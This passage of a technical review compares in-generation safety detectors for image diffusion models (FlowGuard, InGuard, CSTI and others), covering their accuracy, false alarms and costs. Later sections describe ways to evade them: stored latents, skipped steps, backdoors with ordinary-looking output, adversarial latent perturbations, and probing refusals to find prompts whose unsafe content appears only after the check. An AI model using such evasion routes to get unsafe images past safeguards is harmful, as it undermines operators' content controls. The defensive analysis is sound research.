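FlowGuard decodes the current latent rather than an estimate of the clean latent, so the decoded picture still contains much of the noise. It removes the finest detail, which contains a lot of this noise. Its classifier was trained first on nearly finished pictures and then on noisier ones, from as early as step 20 of 50.

The training data contains about 23,000 generation runs from five generators. A vision-language model labeled each run based on its finished picture, and people labeled the test pictures. For four other generators, the team kept the same classifier and trained only a new linear decoder, which needs no safety labels. The table gives the results at step 20. FlowGuard's false positive rates are not published, so those in the last column are calculated from the precision (the share of flagged pictures that were unsafe), the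 recall and the size of each test set.

| Generator | Classifier trained on it? | Unsafe pictures caught | Precision | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 93.5% | 84.9% | 21% |
| FLUX.1 | Yes | 91.7% | 87.7% | 16% |
| FLUX.2 | Yes | 89.7% | 82.5% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 89.0% | 86.9% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 88.4% | 91.7% | 8% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 87.1% | 88.7% | 27% |
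| Z-Image | No | 84.8% | 89.9% | 12% |
| SDXL | No | 66.0% | 83.0% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 65.0% | 85.5% | 9% |

(The published accuracy doesn't quite fit the other figures for four of the generators, so the last column is approximate.)

FlowGuard did nearly as well on Qwen-Image and Z-Image as on the generators it was trained on, but it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. An operator would have to test it on each new generator. All of these false positive rates are too high for a service that refuses every flagged request.

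The team reports that FlowGuard beat existing classifiers by more than 30 percent on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. But those classifiers were also tested on the noisy pictures from step 20, which they were not built for, and one of them flagged everything. The result therefore doesn't show that FlowGuard at step 20 is better than an ordinary classifier on the finished picture. FlowGuard's own F1 rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the end, which gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by deciding early.

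Linear decoding needed less than 500 MiB of graphics memory, whereas the normal decoder needed about 3,100 MiB for one picture and over 28,000 MiB for fifty. The team also reports that linear decoding cut decoding time from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues measured 0.46 seconds for SDXL's normal decoder on a slower graphics card, so 8.1 seconds is surprisingly high and the speedup in practice may be much smaller. The memory and time figures both exclude the classifier that judges the picture. The team did not test FlowGuard on adversarial prompts.

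### InGuard checks the prompt and then the preview

InGuard, from September 2026, combines an embedding filter with a later check of the clean-latent estimate. The filter grades each prompt for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. InGuard refuses the worst prompts and leaves harmless ones unchanged. For those in between, it edits the embedding to remove the unsafe meaning, then generates the picture. This editing turned between 30 and 68 percent of the unsafe pictures into safe ones, depending on the generator, which still leaves many for the later check to detect.

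The Alibaba team built its prompts by having a vision-language model describe real pictures from the internet. It trained a separate latent detector for each of five generators on up to 50,000 examples. To need fewer labeled examples, it first trained the detector to extract ordinary visual features from photographs converted into latents. Converting a photograph took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, compared with 5 to 28 seconds for generating a new example.

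The test used 10,000 other prompts. For comparison, the team built an outer guardrail from a text classifier and a classifier of finished pictures. It refused whatever it flagged. The fourth column of the table shows the share of requests that ended in a safe picture or a refusal. The last column shows the share of harmless requests that the system refused or whose picture it noticeably changed.

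| Generator | Latent check after | F1 below finished-picture check | Safe outcomes, InGuard / outer | Harmless requests disturbed, InGuard / outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 4 of 9 steps | 0.26 points | 98.23% / 98.18% | 2.63% / 9.93% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5 of 10 steps | 0.83 points | 98.78% / 98.76% | 4.52% / 10.63% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 5 of 10 steps | 0.90 points | 97.90% / 97.90% | 3.51% / 9.33% |
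| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 5 of 10 steps | 0.38 points | 98.59% / 97.02% | 2.81% / 10.05% |
| InternVL-U | 9 of 20 steps | 1.71 points | 98.15% / 97.86% | 3.14% / 9.45% |

Without any guardrail, 44 to 57 percent of the pictures were safe.

The latent check was slightly less accurate than the check of the finished picture on every generator, so it can't explain why InGuard disturbed fewer harmless requests. A more likely explanation is that InGuard's prompt classifier was more accurate and that InGuard edited many doubtful requests instead of refusing them.

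The low disturbance rates also leave out prompts that sound risky but produce a safe picture. On Z-Image-Turbo, the latent detector alone found 95.6 percent of the risky pictures and wrongly flagged 9.4 percent of the harmless ones. The same type of network trained on finished pictures found 95.5 percent and wrongly flagged 8.8 percent. Both false alarm rates are much higher than the complete system's 2.63 percent, presumably because they include safe pictures from risky prompts.

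InGuard adds about 100 million parameters to the generator, compared with 371 million for the outer guardrail. Stopping at the latent check avoids 50 to 56 percent of the denoising steps. The InGuard paper does not measure how much time this saves, and editing an embedding offsets some of the saving because InGuard has to re-encode the prompt once for each token in the prompt. The paper leaves adversarial rewording and generators not seen in training to future work.

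### CSTI compares the guided and unguided activations

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), which detects unsafe requests by comparing the network's guided run (with the prompt) and its unguided run (without it). Classifier-free guidance already requires both runs.

At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, CSTI records the activations in one layer near the middle of the network and subtracts the unguided ones from the guided ones. The layer has many channels, each with one value per region of the picture. For each channel, CSTI keeps the mean of the differences and their root mean square, which measures their size regardless of sign. If the differences in four regions are 2, −2, 2 and −2, the mean is 0 but the root mean square is 2. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the two measures together detected 94.5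 percent of the unsafe requests, compared with 85.9 percent for the mean alone and 82.6 percent for the root mean square alone.

A linear classifier converts these numbers into a risk score. For each generator and each kind of harm, the team trained a separate classifier on 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless examples. They then used 200 more harmless examples to set the threshold. CSTI stops a request if

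(1 + number of harmless examples with an equal or higher score) / 201 ≤ 0.075

CSTI stops a request when at most 14 of the 200 harmless examples score as high as the request. With this rule, it wrongly stopped 4.2 percent of harmless requests on average. Using only step 5 would have raised that to 15.9 percent.

Li and colleagues tested CSTI on six collections of nudity prompts and two of violence prompts, many of them adversarial. They also adapted several older detectors to the same generators. The table shows each detector's average detection rate, with nudity and violence weighted equally, when it wrongly flags 5 percent of a set of harmless prompts.

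| Generator | GuardT2I | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.0% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 94.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 39.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 94.8% |
| SDXL | 40.7% | 83.8% | 80.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 41.8% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 92.4% |
| Z-Image | 40.3% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 95.8% |

IGD and Wukong did worse on the two newest generators, which use transformers instead of the older type of network. CSTI did well on both types of generator, but its weakest result, 78.4 percent, was on MMA-Diffusion prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

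Li and colleagues also measured false alarms on OVERT, a collection of harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. After training on 200 of these prompts, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.3 percent of another 1,600 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. IGD and Wukong flagged between 16 and 20 percent. The team doesn't report whether the extra training made CSTI miss more harmful requests.

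These tests count a detection as correct if the prompt is harmful, whatever the picture looks like. *InGuard* reports that only 11 percent of the MMA-Diffusion prompts produced pornography on Z-Image-Turbo, while CSTI flagged 92.9 percent of prompts from the same source on the full version of Z-Image. Li and colleagues flag such prompts deliberately, because even a failed attack may spoil the picture. But their results don't show how well CSTI predicts whether a picture will be unsafe.

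Stopping at step 15 reduced generation time by 61 to 72 percent. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the time fell from 2.7 to 0.8 seconds, and on Z-Image it fell from 62 to 23 seconds. Monitoring generation to the end used almost no extra memory, but the team doesn't report how much time it added. CSTI has no result for an unfamiliar generator because each generator needs its own classifiers.

### Attacks that a prompt filter cannot detect

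Researchers have tested most of these detectors only on attacks that reword the prompt. The table separates those results from what the designs suggest.

| Source of the unsafe content | Can an in-generation detector catch it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | Often | Tests of IGD, Wukong and CSTI |
| Latent altered during generation | Often, if the detector checks after the change | A test by Han and Lee on a different detector |
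| Uploaded picture | Probably, if the result is visibly unsafe | Inference |
| Stored latent from an earlier request | Probably, if the planted content is of a kind the detector knows | Inference |
| Backdoor with an unsafe target | Probably | Inference |
| Backdoor or edit with an ordinary-looking result | No | Follows from the categories the detectors learn |

Han and Lee's system uses a small network to score the clean-latent estimate every few steps. When the score is high, a second network steers the picture away from the unsafe content. Han and Lee tested it by starting generation with a harmless prompt, then switching to an unsafe one partway through and slightly altering the latent. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 without protection, 60 to 72 percent of the pictures were unsafe. With the system running, 28 percent were unsafe when the switch came after 15 of the 50 steps, and 48 percent when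 it came after 35.

The test shows that the content isn't always settled early, so a detector that decides once at step 10 would miss a change at step 15. The test is only indirect evidence about stored latents, because the prompt changed as well as the latent. An ordinary user of a website could not make either change during generation.

FlowGuard and InGuard check the picture's content regardless of where it came from, as a filter on the finished picture does. Wukong should have the same advantage because it compares regions of the picture with fixed words.

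CSTI may not detect content that comes from a stored latent, because it subtracts the activations without the prompt from the activations with it. Suppose an activation is 5 with the prompt and 4 without it, so the difference is 1. If the latent adds 3 to both, they become 8 and 7, and the difference is still 1. Real networks are not this simple, so some trace of the latent might remain, but CSTI mostly measures what the prompt contributes. It might do better against a backdoor, since a trigger in the prompt affects only the run that uses the prompt.

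A service that reuses stored latents can also skip up to half of the generation steps, possibly including the one at which the detector normally runs. CSTI would lose all three of its measurements if generation resumed at step 25. The operator could check every latent before storing it, which would also protect all later requests that use it.

Like image checkers, these detectors would miss an attack that removes a person's headscarf or a backdoor that makes the model draw every doctor as a man. InGuard recognizes five cartoon characters, so it might catch one of them planted in a stored latent, but not a company's logo.

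### Limits on who can use these detectors

Like most backdoor detectors, detectors that check during generation need access to the generator's internals, so only the person or company running the generator can use them. People who run a downloaded model can remove these detectors as easily as they can remove Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

Detectors usually need more training when the generator changes. FlowGuard needs the least, only a new linear decoder, but its results on SDXL suggest that may not be enough. CSTI also relies on the unguided run, so if the generator works without classifier-free guidance, the operator would have to add that run at the steps where CSTI takes its measurements.

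Early checks may also miss details that are small or appear late. The first steps mainly determine the layout, so a check at step 5 or 10 probably can't detect an offensive slogan on a sign. FlowGuard's previews are 128 pixels wide and deliberately blurred, which makes small lettering hard to recognize at any step.

An attacker who knows the detector can try to evade it. Han and Lee tested this by optimizing small changes to the latent. Their network normally missed 4 percent of the unsafe cases. That rose to 9 percent when the changes only aimed to make the picture more unsafe, 13 percent when they also aimed to fool the network, and 17 percent when they targeted the whole system. (The team counted misses against two automatic classifiers, so unsafe content that those classifiers also missed is not included.)

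These attackers could alter the latent directly, which gives them more power than someone who can only type prompts. But the evaluations of IGD, Wukong and CSTI used existing attack methods, which were not designed to evade in-generation detectors. An attacker who could see the service's refusals might find prompts whose unsafe content appears only after the check. The operator could make this harder by checking at several steps, as FlowGuard can, taking the highest score from the steps it checks. But each additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

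### When an earlier check is worth the cost

A check on the finished picture has more information to use than an early check. InGuard's early check came within 2 F1 points of a check on the finished picture but never scored higher. Checking the finished picture also works with any generator, can use the best image classifier available, and catches details that appear late. The main advantages of an early check are that it saves computing and gives the operator a chance to change the picture.

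Based on Wukong's published times, its detector saves time overall if it stops more than roughly 2 percent of all requests. The detector takes 0.124 seconds for every request, and stopping at step 10 saves about 6.1 seconds (0.124 / 6.1 is about 2 percent). A service with one harmful request in 1,000 would reach that rate only through false alarms. If most of its requests were attempts to get around the rules, the detector would easily save more time than it takes.

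Slower generators and faster detectors lower the break-even point. On Z-Image, CSTI saves 39 seconds for every request it stops. If it took 0.01 seconds to run, it would break even by stopping about one in 3,900 requests. But it would also wrongly refuse 4.2 percent of harmless requests, which would matter far more to most services than the computing time.

An operator could avoid many of these refusals by stopping only the requests with very high scores and checking the other pictures once they are finished. This would save less computing but leave the doubtful cases to the more accurate check. The operator could also use the early score to choose which finished pictures get a slower, more careful examination.

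The other reason to check early is that the system can still change the picture during generation. Han and Lee's system reduced the share of unsafe pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 41 to 21 percent for ordinary prompts and from 49 to 17 percent for adversarial ones. Users get a picture instead of a refusal, but about one in five is still unsafe, so the operator would also need to check the finished picture. The two checks would probably make some of the same mistakes, because both judge the same picture.
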